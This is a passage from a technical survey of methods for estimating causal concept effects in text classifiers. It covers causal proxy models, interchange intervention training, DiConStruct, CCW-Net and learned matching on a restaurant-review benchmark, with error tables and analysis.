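The same inference works for the other classifiers and tasks. The "no effect" rows in the table use TCAV's L2 error, except for the LSTM, where they use CausaLM's because its estimates are even closer to zero. These rows are inferred, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little.

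| Classes | Estimate | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-2 | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | No effect | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Five | Approx | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Five | S-Learner | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Three | No effect | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Three | Approx | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Three | S-Learner | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Two | No effect | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
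| Two | Approx | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Two | S-Learner | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

On L2, Approx clearly beats predicting no effect only with two classes, and the S-Learner only with five. With three classes, neither does.

If f always gave one class a probability of 1, the L2 error for a pair would be 0 when the estimate had the right class and 1.41 when it did not. Under this assumption, BERT's five-class scores would mean that an edit changes the predicted rating in 58% of pairs, and that the match's predicted rating differs from the edited review's in 57%. With two classes, the figures would be 22% and 13%. Two reviews with the same labels often differ by a star, but they are usually both positive or both negative.

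The S-Learner has the opposite problem with two classes. If an edit reverses f's prediction in one pair out of five, reporting the average change of 0.2 for every pair gives an average L2 error of 0.45, while reporting no change gives 0.28. The S-Learner's error is below 0.45 because the labels help identify which predictions will change, but its moderate estimates still poorly match the changes in a nearly certain classifier's output.

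Near-zero estimates also explain a result that puzzled Abraham and colleagues. TCAV's norm difference for BERT is 0.30 with two classes, much better than the random baseline's 0.52, but 0.78 with five classes, worse than the baseline's 0.67. TCAV's estimates are tiny in both tasks, while the true effects are larger with five classes.

### Was the comparison fair?

One objection is that the benchmark used some methods for a purpose their inventors did not intend. TCAV originally counted positive slopes over a whole class, and ConceptSHAP discovered its own concepts instead of using labelled ones. Abraham and colleagues reply that TCAV's inventors had suggested using the size of the slopes. Even so, the results show only that these scores estimate individual concept effects poorly. They do not test whether TCAV can detect, for example, that a network relies on captions.

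The objection is stronger for INLP and CausaLM, which can only remove a concept. Abraham and colleagues don't say that they limited scoring to removals, and only about 30% of the changes in the whole data set are removals, again counting each pair in both directions. A separate score for removals would have been fairer. In their 2026 benchmark, Toker and colleagues apply LEACE only to disease detection, where a value of zero naturally means that a symptom is absent. Guerner and colleagues' experiment suggests that INLP was at a real disadvantage, but that removing this disadvantage would not have made it as accurate as Approx in estimating the size of effects.

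The references are also imperfect, because two people can edit the same review differently. The data include 176 pairs of edits with the same original and the same goal. In 132 of these pairs, both edits have a majority star rating, and in most of those the ratings differ by at most one star. Even a one-star difference can matter, because L2 ignores the order of the stars. If f is certain of four stars for one edit and five for the other, the distance between its outputs is 1.41. The problem is smaller with two or three classes, because many ratings that differ by one star then fall in the same class.

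If this noise is unrelated to a method's errors, it adds the same amount to every method's expected squared L2 error. It also cannot account for most of the error with five classes. A network that Wu and colleagues trained on human edits reached an L2 error of 0.45 for BERT against the same kind of reference, compared with 0.81 for Approx. The network may have done better partly by learning the editors' habits, but the gap still leaves considerable room for better estimates.

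## Causal proxy models, 2022 to 2024

The network that reached an L2 error of 0.45 for BERT is a causal proxy model. Wu and colleagues described the method in a September 2022 preprint and published it in 2023 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. The figures below come from the preprint.

Approx needs a new approximate counterfactual for every explanation, whereas a causal proxy model uses them only during training. Wu and colleagues leave f unchanged and train P, which starts as an exact copy of f, on pairs of a real review x and an approximate counterfactual x̃. P is trained to reproduce f's output on x and to predict f's output on x̃ without reading x̃. After training, P can estimate effects for reviews that have no counterfactual.

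P needs a signal indicating which concept changes and to what value. This signal is a marker added to the text in the input version, and a swap of activations inside the network in the hidden-state version.

### The input version

Each combination of a concept and a new value, such as "service becomes good", has its own marker, an artificial word whose meaning P learns during training. The four restaurant concepts have three values each, which makes twelve markers. The loss for one pair is

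loss = CE(f(x), P(x)) + 3 · CE(f(x̃), P(x + marker))

CE is the cross-entropy, CE(a, b) = −Σ_k a_k log b_k, which is smallest when the predicted probabilities b equal the target probabilities a. Wu and colleagues first divide both networks' logits by a "temperature" of 2, which makes the probabilities more even.

For the invented lobster review, f gives probabilities of 0.02, 0.08, 0.20, 0.50 and 0.20 for one to five stars. For the version with the friendly waiter, it gives 0.01, 0.02, 0.07, 0.30 and 0.60. In the first term of the loss, P's input is the original review and its target is the first list. In the second term, its input is the same review followed by the marker for good service, and its target is the second list. A copy of f that ignored the marker would return the first list for both inputs, and its cross-entropy in the second term, calculated without the temperature, would be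 1.38. Training can reduce this to 0.98, the value when P returns the second list exactly.

To explain a new review, the analyst adds the marker, runs P, and subtracts f's actual output:

estimated ICaCE(x) = P(x + marker) − f(x)

Unlike Approx, this requires no concept labels for the new review.

### Interchange intervention training

The hidden-state version uses a method from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. Their aim was to make a network compute its answer in a chosen way. They write down a causal model, which is a simple program with named intermediate variables, and assign a group of the network's neurons to each variable. Training then repeats four steps:

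1. Run the network on two inputs, a base and a source.
2. Copy the values of one group of neurons from the source run into the base run, and finish the base run with them.
3. Make the corresponding swap in the causal model.
4. Adjust the network so that its output moves closer to the causal model's output.

A small network of theirs shows why correct answers are not enough. It computes "A and B" from two inputs that are each 0 or 1:

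h₁ = 0.45A + 0.05B
h₂ = 0.05A + 0.5B

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1, which is correct for all four inputs. The causal model has one variable for A and one for B, aligned with h₁ and h₂. Suppose the base has A = 0 and B = 1, and the source has A = 1 and B = 0. Copying the source's value for A into the base should make both inputs true. But h₁ from the source is 0.45 and h₂ from the base is 0.5, so the sum is 0.95 and the network outputs "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps give the wrong output, so the accuracy is 81.25%. A single training step on one of these six swaps corrected them all.

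Geiger and colleagues prove that if the loss is zero for every base and source, the causal model is a correct, simplified description of how the network computes its output.

### The hidden-state version

In a causal proxy model, each concept has a slice of P's hidden state, the numbers P computes on the way to its output. For BERT, each slice is 192 of the 768 numbers that represent the first token in layer 10, so the four slices together fill the whole vector.

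Consider the lobster review again, with good service as the change. P reads the lobster review up to layer 10. It also reads a source, which can be any training review with good service, for example "Charming staff, but my steak was cold". The 192 numbers for service from the source replace those from the lobster review, and P finishes its computation. The target is f's output on the version with the friendly waiter, as before. The loss is

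loss = CE(f(x), P(x)) + L_labels + 3 · CE(f(x̃), P(x with the slice from s))

where s is the source. The middle term, L_labels, is the error of a small network that predicts each concept's label from its slice.

The cold steak should not affect the prediction for the lobster review. If the service slice also carried information about food, each swap would bring in food information from a random source and make P's prediction worse. Training therefore pushes information about service into this slice and information about other concepts out of it.

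### What Wu and colleagues trained and compared

Wu and colleagues explained the four classifiers from the 2022 benchmark (BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and the LSTM). They trained separate proxies on two kinds of pair. The first kind used the edits that crowdworkers had written for the training set, which gave 19,684 pairs. For the second, they sampled pairs of reviews that differed in the label of exactly one concept, drawing from the 1,755 reviews on which f was trained. This gave 74,574 pairs, or about 42 per review. Approx uses the same kind of match as these sampled counterfactuals.

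For comparison, they gave the same extra data to the S-Learner. They also had GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, rewrite about 4,000 reviews with each of two kinds of prompt, for around 50 dollars per set. One kind contained six human edits and the other contained four sampled pairs, each followed by the review to be changed. They then ran f on the rewrites.

The table shows errors on the benchmark's test set (lower is better). "Best of 2022" is the lowest score any earlier method achieved in each column.

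| Method | Pairs | BERT, L2 | BERT, cosine | BERT, norm | RoBERTa, L2 | GPT-2, L2 | LSTM, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 2022 | none | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Approx | sampled | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| S-Learner | sampled | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| GPT-3 | sampled | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Proxy, input | sampled | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
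| Proxy, hidden-state | sampled | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| S-Learner | edits | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| GPT-3 | edits | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Proxy, input | edits | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Proxy, hidden-state | edits | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.54 |

Both proxies have a lower L2 error than every 2022 method, for all four classifiers and both kinds of pair. They also clearly beat an estimate of no effect, which would score about 0.82 for BERT. Across all three distances, they beat the 2022 methods in every case but one. The hidden-state proxy trained on sampled pairs has a norm difference of 0.45 for RoBERTa, the same as Approx in 2022.

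The input proxy's cosine distance of 0.46 on sampled pairs is only a modest improvement in direction over a random baseline. In an appendix, Wu and colleagues ran f on a training review drawn at random, without matching any labels, and subtracted f(x). For BERT, this gave a cosine distance of 0.53, better than Approx or any other method from 2022. A likely reason is that a random review usually has a different rating from x, so the subtraction takes probability away from the right class. A match with almost the same rating gives a tiny difference that can point in any direction. The input proxy's gain on L2 error is much clearer, since the random review's error was 0.84.

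GPT-3 did about as well as the proxies when its prompt contained human edits, and it did better than both on the LSTM. It did much worse with sampled pairs, because the examples in its prompt then replaced one review with an unrelated one. In one case, the input was a complaint from a couple who had been excited to visit a famous chef's restaurant. GPT-3's output, "The service was amazing and the food was alright," left out the couple, the chef and the prices.

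### Where the improvement comes from

The S-Learner hardly gained from the extra pairs. Wu and colleagues conclude that the proxies' lead most likely comes from training on counterfactual targets rather than from the additional data. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the S-Learner takes only four labels per review as input and so could not have learned from the wording of the edits, however many it received.

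The tests on the hidden-state proxy are more convincing. With human edits, its L2 error for BERT is 0.45. Removing the label term raises the error only to 0.47, but removing the swaps from training raises it to 0.79. Performing the swaps in f itself, without further training, gives an error of 0.80. The proxy therefore needs the counterfactual targets, and learning to predict concept labels from its slices can't replace them.

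The choice of source also affects the proxy's error. When Wu and colleagues drew sources at random, ignoring the value of the target concept, the L2 error of the proxy trained on sampled pairs rose from 0.60 to 0.74. When they chose sources by predicted labels instead of human ones, the error was 0.61.

Two choices slightly favour the proxies. Wu and colleagues decided when to stop training by checking the cosine distance on the development set, whose references are human edits, so even the proxies trained on sampled pairs benefited from some human edits. For the hidden-state version, they also chose the layer and slice width based on test-set scores. Neither choice is likely to explain the large difference between 0.81 and 0.63.

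### What a proxy learns from sampled matches

Suppose x could receive any of n matches, m₁ to m_n, with equal probability. Over many training steps, the second term of the input version's loss averages to

−(1/n) · Σ_i Σ_k f(m_i)_k log P_k = −Σ_k f̄_k log P_k

where f̄ is the average of f's outputs over the n matches. The right-hand side is the cross-entropy between f̄ and P, so it is smallest when P = f̄. If one match has a probability of 0.50 for five stars and another has 0.26, the best prediction is 0.38. At the optimum, the proxy returns the average output over all the matches that x could have received.

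A temperature of 2 changes the average slightly, because P learns the average of the softened probabilities, and reading its output at the normal temperature sharpens that average again. For example, if two matches in a two-class task have outputs of (0.99, 0.01) and (0.50, 0.50), their plain average is (0.745, 0.255), but P would return (0.85, 0.15).

Apart from this distortion, the proxy estimates the same quantity as an average over many random matches. By the formulas for matching, its chance error has a variance of s², compared with 2s² for a single match. If chance were the only source of error, typical errors should be smaller by a factor of √2, which can be roughly checked against the published scores.

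| Classifier | One random match, L2 | The same divided by √2 | Input proxy | Hidden-state proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| RoBERTa | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| GPT-2 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| LSTM | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

The check is only rough because the benchmark averages the lengths of errors, not their squares. Still, the proxies come close to the predicted values and never beat them, so their advantage over Approx on sampled pairs is about what averaging alone would give. An analyst could get much of this advantage by averaging f's outputs over many matches, without training a network.

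Unlike a direct average, the proxy needs no labels for a new review, because it infers the concepts from the text. It also returns an estimate when no real review has the required combination of labels, but that estimate is an extrapolation, and the output does not identify it as one.

A proxy model trained on biased matches learns their bias. In the earlier example, matches with good food mention wine too often, which adds 0.2 stars to the estimate. Sampling more pairs would make the proxy's estimate more precise, but it would still be 0.2 stars too high.

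*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) derives a similar result for networks that learn concepts from another model's imperfect labels. The errors do no harm if they are uncorrelated, on average, with the features that the underlying network has learned. For the same reason, random differences between matches do not harm a proxy. The excess of wine is harmful because it is correlated with good food, which P can associate with the marker.

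Human edits give the proxy a better target. An edit keeps the guest, the dishes and most of the style, so the average over possible edits depends on the details of x, not just its labels. This probably explains much of the drop from 0.63 to 0.45 for BERT. The rest may come from the crowdworkers' editing habits, which also appear in the test references.

### Replacing f with its proxy

P also copies f's ordinary behaviour, so Wu and colleagues suggest that a developer could deploy P in place of f and use it both to predict the ratings and to explain those predictions. They tested P on both tasks.

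P usually classifies about as well as f. BERT has a macro-F1 of 0.70 on the five ratings, and its four proxies score between 0.67 and 0.70. For RoBERTa and GPT-2, no proxy scores more than 0.01 below the original. The LSTM scores 0.60, and its proxies vary more, from 0.54 to 0.60.

To measure self-explanation, they replaced f with P in the reference effect, which becomes P(x̃) − P(x). The L2 errors were as follows:

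| Proxy and pairs | BERT: f / itself | RoBERTa: f / itself | GPT-2: f / itself | LSTM: f / itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input, sampled | 0.63 / 0.63 | 0.66 / 0.66 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.66 / 0.66 |
| Hidden-state, sampled | 0.60 / 0.52 | 0.67 / 0.63 | 0.51 / 0.41 | 0.64 / 0.41 |
| Input, edits | 0.45 / 0.42 | 0.46 / 0.40 | 0.41 / 0.38 | 0.52 / 0.46 |
| Hidden-state, edits | 0.45 / 0.38 | 0.47 / 0.37 | 0.41 / 0.36 | 0.54 / 0.42 |

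Wu and colleagues write that both versions explain themselves better than they explain f. On L2, this holds for three of the four rows. The exception is the input proxy trained on sampled pairs, which has the same L2, cosine distance and norm difference scores whether it explains itself or f. Identical scores would be expected if this proxy copied f's ordinary outputs almost perfectly.

Some of the other improvements could arise simply because P reacts less strongly to edits than f does, which would make its reference effects smaller and shrink every L2 error. Wu and colleagues do not report how well an estimate of no effect would do for P. However, the cosine distance, which does not depend on the size of the effects, also improved in most cases, for example from 0.50 to 0.42 for the LSTM's hidden-state proxy on sampled pairs.

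Even a perfect explanation of the proxy's predictions does not tell a regulator why f rejected an applicant before the company replaced f with the proxy.

### What the slices show about f

The hidden-state version also lets an analyst trace which words influence the output through each concept's slice. Wu and colleagues did this for a review whose writer complained about loud music and tasteless decorations but praised friendly waiters and delicious pasta. "Loud" had the most negative influence through the noise slice, while "friendly" and "waiter" had the most positive influence through the service slice, although "delicious" wrongly appeared there too.

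These contrasts are missing both in f and in a proxy trained with the label term but without swaps. The neat separation therefore comes from the swaps and cannot show how f processes the review. The small "A and B" network also shows that two networks can agree on every input and still respond differently when someone swaps their internal values. The guarantee by Geiger and colleagues does not cover the relation between P and f, because it relates a network to the causal model used to train it. No part of the training compares P's hidden states with f's.

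This matters when someone uses the slices to find or repair a fault in f, but not when estimating a concept effect, which depends only on f's outputs.

The separation is also incomplete, or at least hard to verify. Wu and colleagues tried to remove the influence of food by swapping in slices from reviews that do not mention it. The correlation between BERT's predicted ratings and the food labels fell by 57.5%, but the correlations with other concepts changed too. Some of that change would occur even if the slices separated the concepts perfectly, because good food tends to go with good service.

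### The cost of a proxy

Each proxy works for only one classifier, whereas a set of matches or edited reviews can be reused for others. Wu and colleagues trained each proxy for up to 30 passes over the pairs, and the hidden-state version also requires a search for the best layer and slice width. Developers have to repeat this work every time they update the classifier. Adding a concept requires collecting new pairs and training again.

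Explaining a review then takes only one run of P and one of f with the input version, plus a run on the source with the hidden-state version. Proxies are therefore most attractive for a classifier that stays in use for a long time and needs many explanations.

Starting from a copy of f also requires access to f's weights. The losses use only f's outputs, so in principle an analyst could train a different network to explain a classifier that a company offers only as an online service. Wu and colleagues did not test this.

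### DiConStruct: an explainer built on a causal graph

A causal proxy model does not explicitly represent how concepts influence one another. In *DiConStruct*, Moreira, Bono and colleagues (2024) built these relationships into the explainer. Most of the team worked at Feedzai, a payment fraud detection company, where an analyst may have to judge quickly whether a suspicious transaction is legitimate.

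Their explainer learns to imitate f's score, as a causal proxy does on real inputs, but it has to compute the score through a causal graph of concepts. The graph comes from experts or from an algorithm that infers causal links from data. A network first reads the input and produces one number, u_k, for each concept k. This number stands for everything that affects the concept from outside the graph. The explainer then works through the graph from causes to effects:

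logit(ĉ_k) = b_k + logit(u_k) + Σ_j w_jk · logit(ĉ_j)

Here ĉ_k is the predicted probability that concept k is present, and the sum runs over the concepts j that directly cause concept k. The constant b_k and the weights w_jk are learned, and logit(p) is log(p / (1 − p)). A similar equation, without u, gives the explainer's estimate of f's score. The training loss combines the errors in predicting f's score and the concept labels with a penalty for dependence among the u_k.

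Suppose, with invented weights, that a cough affects a sore throat with a weight of 0.5, and that the cough and the sore throat affect a diagnosis score with weights of 0.4 and 0.6. Lowering the cough's logit by 2 directly lowers the score's logit by 0.8. It also lowers the sore throat's logit by 1, which lowers the score's logit by another 0.6. The total effect on the score's logit is therefore −1.4.

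Moreira and colleagues call their result a total concept effect, but their instructions are to hold the predictions for all other concepts fixed. Followed literally, those instructions would give only the direct effect, −0.8.

The explainer was tested on recognising warblers among 11,788 photographs of birds and on detecting fraud in a retailer's transactions. Fidelity is 1 minus the average absolute difference between the scores given by the explainer and the classifier f.

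| Explainer | Fidelity, birds | Fidelity, fraud |
|---|---|---|
| DiConStruct, same weights for every input | 94.3% | 96.6% |
| DiConStruct, weights that vary by input | 98.8% | 99.3% |
| Concept bottleneck trained to imitate f | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| Ordinary network trained to imitate f | 96.3% | 97.9% |

A concept bottleneck is a network that first predicts the concepts and then computes its answer from them alone. DiConStruct has about the same fidelity with fixed weights, and much higher fidelity when the weights vary. However, the varying weights depend on f's own score for the input, which is what the explainer is supposed to reproduce, and Moreira and colleagues attribute the higher fidelity to this. An explainer can also get a high fidelity here without using the input at all. Only 12.6% of the birds are warblers, so if f's average score is similar, an explainer that always returned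 zero would have a fidelity of about 87%.

The larger problem is that fidelity is measured only on real inputs. Moreira and colleagues have no reference effects, and their loss has no term for f's output on a counterfactual. In this respect, their explainer is closer to an S-Learner than to a causal proxy model. Like the S-Learner in the earlier example of poor overlap, it could fit f perfectly on real inputs and still get an effect badly wrong.

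Moreira and colleagues require that, for a causal explanation to be valid, the concepts completely account for the classifier's behaviour and the outside influences on the concepts are independent. They concede that completeness is a strong assumption that many tasks may not satisfy. Their explainer handles only concepts that are either present or absent.

One clear benefit of a separate explainer over building the concepts into the classifier is that it leaves f's accuracy unchanged. A concept bottleneck trained to do the classification itself detected 67% of warblers at a 5% false-alarm rate, compared with 79% for f. On fraud, it detected 47%, compared with 63% for f.

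### Related methods in 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly focused on building causal structure into networks. The software library *pyvene* (2024) supports interchange intervention training. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) uses this training method to forecast blood sugar in people with type 1 diabetes, but neither work explains an existing classifier.

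The most similar recent method is CCW-Net, from Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*. They freeze a trained network, convert its last layer into one vector per concept, and train a new output layer that takes only these vectors as input. During training, they replace a concept's vector and compare the outputs before and after, as in the hidden-state proxy.

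The targets differ, however. CCW-Net's training penalises any change in output when an absent concept's vector is replaced with one that represents its presence, whereas a causal proxy model should predict how much f's output changes when a concept is added. Rountree and colleagues also state that the effects they measure belong to their wrapper, so the results do not describe the original network.

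Their experiments are still relevant to explainers such as DiConStruct, because they suggest that an explainer can predict the right concepts while its output depends on others. In a simulated aircraft-control task with four concepts, two of which were active at any time, an earlier wrapper predicted its two pairs of concepts with accuracies of 91% and 98%. The active concepts accounted for only 50% of the measured effect on its output, which is what an even spread over all four would give. In CCW-Net they accounted for 94.5%, or 88.1% without the causal losses, so most of the improvement came from the architecture.

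*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) still uses a causal graph, but not a proxy model. It generates counterfactual photographs and runs the original classifier, f, on them. If the change is from young to old, for example, the graph also makes grey hair and glasses more likely. This method measures f's own response, but it depends on an image generator.

Causal proxy models have had less scrutiny. Toker and colleagues list erasure, counterfactual generation, matching and concept attribution among the methods they tested in their 2026 benchmark, but not causal proxy models. The direct evidence for these models therefore still comes mainly from tests on short restaurant reviews and classifiers from 2022 or earlier.

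## Learned matching and averaging over several matches, 2023 to 2024

Each causal proxy model explains only one classifier, so Gat and colleagues looked for an explainer that can be built without access to f. Their work appeared as a preprint in 2023 and at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. Like Approx, their method subtracts f's output on the original review from its output on another real review, but it uses a trained network to rank the candidates by similarity to the original. The estimate can average over several of the top-ranked candidates.

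### Training an encoder to rank candidates

The network is an encoder, which turns a text x into a list of several hundred numbers, φ(x). The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

s(x, m) = φ(x) · φ(m) / (‖φ(x)‖ ‖φ(m)‖)

The candidate set contains only reviews with the new value of the target concept, and the match is the candidate most similar to x.

An ordinary encoder gives high similarity to texts that use similar words, even if one praises the food and the other complains about it. Gat and colleagues therefore train a separate encoder for each concept, so that similarity follows a fixed ranking of four kinds of text. They illustrate the ranking for the lobster review, with service changed from bad to good:

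| Rank | Kind of text | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Counterfactual | "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter." |
| 2 | Valid match | "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service." |
| 3 | Wrong edit | "Excellent lobster and rude waiter." |
| 4 | Invalid match | "Too expensive for a loud chaos with bland food." |

A valid match is a real review with the right labels for the other concepts, and an invalid match has at least one wrong label. The wrong edit deletes the mention of the decor instead of changing what the review says about the waiter. The published example lists the edit's service as good, which must be a mistake. The edit shares most of its words with the original, so an ordinary encoder would probably rank it above the pizza review. It still ranks above an invalid match because it keeps the original's style and syntax.

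Training uses a contrastive loss, which is small when the encoder places the better of two texts closer to the original:

loss = −log [ exp(s₊/τ) / (exp(s₊/τ) + exp(s₋/τ)) ]

Here s₊ is the original's similarity to the better text, s₋ is its similarity to the worse one, and τ is a constant set to 0.1. If the friendly-waiter version has a similarity of 0.8 and the pizza review 0.6, the loss is 0.13. Swapping the two similarities raises it to 2.13. The four kinds of text form six pairs, and the total loss is meant to have one term for each pair, but the published formula includes one pair twice and omits the pair of valid and invalid matches.

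The training texts come from a mixture of real and generated reviews:

1. Concept classifiers predict the labels of all training reviews, which sorts them into valid and invalid matches for any given review.
2. ChatGPT writes up to ten counterfactuals for each review, as well as wrong edits.
3. The concept classifiers check the counterfactuals, and those that also change another concept are thrown out.
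4. The encoder trains on one text of each kind per review, and the version with the lowest loss on the development set is kept.

Picking the version with the lowest ICaCE error might give a better encoder, but it would require running the classifier f, so the encoder would no longer be independent of f.

A match from the encoder takes much less time than a rewrite because the language model isn't used after training. The encoder is also faster than Approx, which takes 0.86 seconds for one review because it runs three concept classifiers. Neither matching method takes longer to find 100 matches instead of one, or to search 1,000 candidate texts instead of 250. ChatGPT takes about 4.5 seconds to rewrite one review 100 times.

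### Errors with one match and with ten

For the main test, Gat and colleagues randomly split 1,463 training reviews from the 2022 benchmark in half. They trained the encoder and the concept classifiers on one half and used the other, about 730 reviews, as the candidate set. They explained five models. Three of them, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), BERT and RoBERTa, had been trained on the original reviews. The other two, versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, rated the reviews from a prompt, without such training.

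The table gives the average of three distances (L2 error, cosine distance and norm difference) over the five models and 24 concept changes. This average has no natural unit, but it is good enough for comparing methods.

| Method | One match or rewrite | Ten |
|---|---|---|
| Random candidate with the new value | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Propensity score | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Encoder trained to predict star ratings | 0.66 | 0.53 |
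| Ordinary sentence encoder | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Approx | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Learned matching | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| ChatGPT, no examples in the prompt | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT, three examples in the prompt | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| T5, trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Learned matching has the lowest average error of any matching method. With one match, it also has the lowest L2 error for each of the five models.

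Propensity-score matching does worse than choosing matches at random, but this version estimates the score from the whole review. The scores of the two groups being matched then hardly overlap, so the closest candidates are the reviews whose praise of the service is hardest to recognise, and these are unlikely to be good matches. The result is weak evidence about how well a score computed from the other concepts would work.

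The encoder trained on star ratings finds reviews with about the same rating as the original, which makes the direction of the estimate unreliable. For BERT, the encoder's cosine distance with one match is 0.79, compared with 0.58 for Approx.

Language-model rewrites do far better than every matching method. The prompts with examples need only 12 human edits, three for each concept. T5, a much smaller model than ChatGPT, does even better, but like the proxies trained on human edits, it may have learned the crowdworkers' editing habits. ChatGPT was not trained on those edits in this experiment, but it was given the same task as the workers, editing a short review. Toker and colleagues suspect that this shared task is why rewrites do better here, since matches did better on their own data, where the references are not human edits.

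### How much of the gain is noise reduction

Averaging over ten reviews chosen at random from those with the new value of the target concept gives a lower average error than using one review with all the right labels (0.54 against 0.58). For L2 error, this holds for all five models. Random selection does not control for confounding, and an average over very many such reviews would approach the average output for all reviews with the new value. On this benchmark, differences between individual reviews evidently cause more error than confounding does.

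One match from the trained encoder is still slightly better than ten random ones, at 0.52, but its advantage comes from L2 and the norm difference. On cosine distance, ten random matches are at least as good for all five models. For BERT, the figures are 0.51 with ten random matches and 0.55 with the single trained match.

The gains from using the trained encoder and from averaging over several matches partly overlap. Starting from one random match, averaging over ten lowers the error by 0.12 and using the encoder lowers it by 0.14, but doing both lowers it by only 0.20. This overlap would be expected if the encoder works partly by finding reviews similar to the original in style and length, since that reduces chance error, as averaging does.

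If chance were the only source of error, the error's variance would be proportional to 1 + 1/K, as derived earlier for K matches drawn at random. Averaging ten matches instead of one would then reduce the typical error to √(1.1/2), or 74%, of its former size. For BERT, Approx's L2 error would fall from 0.81 to 0.60. It fell to 0.68, or 84% of its former size, so noise reduction explains the improvement, but noise is not the only source of error. Averaging more matches does not remove the error from wrong concept labels or from unlabelled differences between real and counterfactual reviews. Some inputs may also have had fewer than ten valid matches.

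The scores for K = 1 and K = 10 can show roughly how much averaging over more matches could reduce the error. Suppose the squared error is A + B/K, where B is the part that varies from match to match and A is everything else. The two scores then determine A and B, and √A is the error that would remain with an unlimited supply of equally good matches. The calculation is rough because the benchmark averages errors, not their squares.

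| Method, explaining BERT | L2, K = 1 | L2, K = 10 | Implied limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Approx | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Learned matching | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| ChatGPT with examples | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

In each case, averaging over more than ten matches or rewrites would add little. ChatGPT gains the least from averaging, presumably because its ten rewrites of a review are very similar and contain the same mistakes.

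Averaging also makes matching competitive with the causal proxies that Wu and colleagues trained on sampled pairs. For BERT, those proxies had L2 errors of 0.63 and 0.60, while averaging ten learned matches gives an error of 0.63 and averaging ten Approx matches gives 0.68. The two experiments used different training data for BERT and weighted the concept changes differently, so small differences between these errors mean little. Still, the results support the suspicion that much of a proxy's advantage over a single match comes from averaging.

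Gat and colleagues give another reason to use several rewrites when one concept influences another. They told GPT-4 that a cough can affect the throat and asked it for two versions of the patient's message with a milder cough. The throat stayed painful in one version and was only slightly sore in the other. Both are plausible, and the total effect of the cough is an average over such possibilities. But the average is right only if the language model produces each possibility about as often as it would really occur, a problem Gat and colleagues leave to future research.

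### When more matches make the estimate worse

For DistilBERT, Gat and colleagues ranked matches with a trained encoder and measured the L2 error of an estimate based only on the best match, only on the second best, and so on. The error rose steadily from the best match down, so the encoder's similarity is a useful guide to how well a review stands in for the counterfactual.

As K increases, the estimate benefits from averaging over more matches, but the added matches are worse. The L2 error fell until K reached about 20 and then rose, and at K = 100 it was back to its single-match level. The test covered only concept changes with more than 250 candidates, so 100 matches could be as much as 40% of the candidates, at which point the encoder's ranking no longer excludes much.

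For the other matching methods tested, the error rose more gradually after its minimum because their rankings were less informative. Gat and colleagues chose K = 10 arbitrarily for their main results and note that K = 20 would have suited their encoder better. They suggest that future methods could choose K separately for each input.

### Adding the right answer to the candidate set

A poor match can mean that the encoder failed to select a better candidate or that there was none. To distinguish the two, Gat and colleagues added the benchmark's human edits to the candidate set. The average error with one match fell from 0.52 to 0.09, well below the 0.28 of the best rewriting method. If the error were still 0.52 whenever the encoder missed the human edit, it would have found that edit about five times in six.

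So the encoder can usually find a counterfactual when the candidates include one. In practice they never do, and an edited copy of the original is much easier to find than a suitable review by another guest. The test shows that better candidates would help, but it doesn't show that the encoder picks the best match among ordinary reviews.

Gat and colleagues also examined how much the encoder relies on shared wording by leaving one or more kinds of text out of the training. They tested each encoder on the ordinary candidates, on a set with the human edits added, and on a set with ChatGPT's wrong edits added. The table gives L2 errors, averaged over the five models.

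| Texts used in training | Ordinary candidates | Human edits added | Wrong edits added |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| No wrong edits | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.83 |
| No valid matches | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| No counterfactuals | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| No generated text | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.72 |

The encoder that never saw wrong edits in training is the best at finding human edits but the worst at rejecting wrong ones. It apparently learned to pick near-copies of the original, whether or not they change the right concept. Training on all four kinds of text prevents this, though the encoder then performs slightly worse when the human edits are present.

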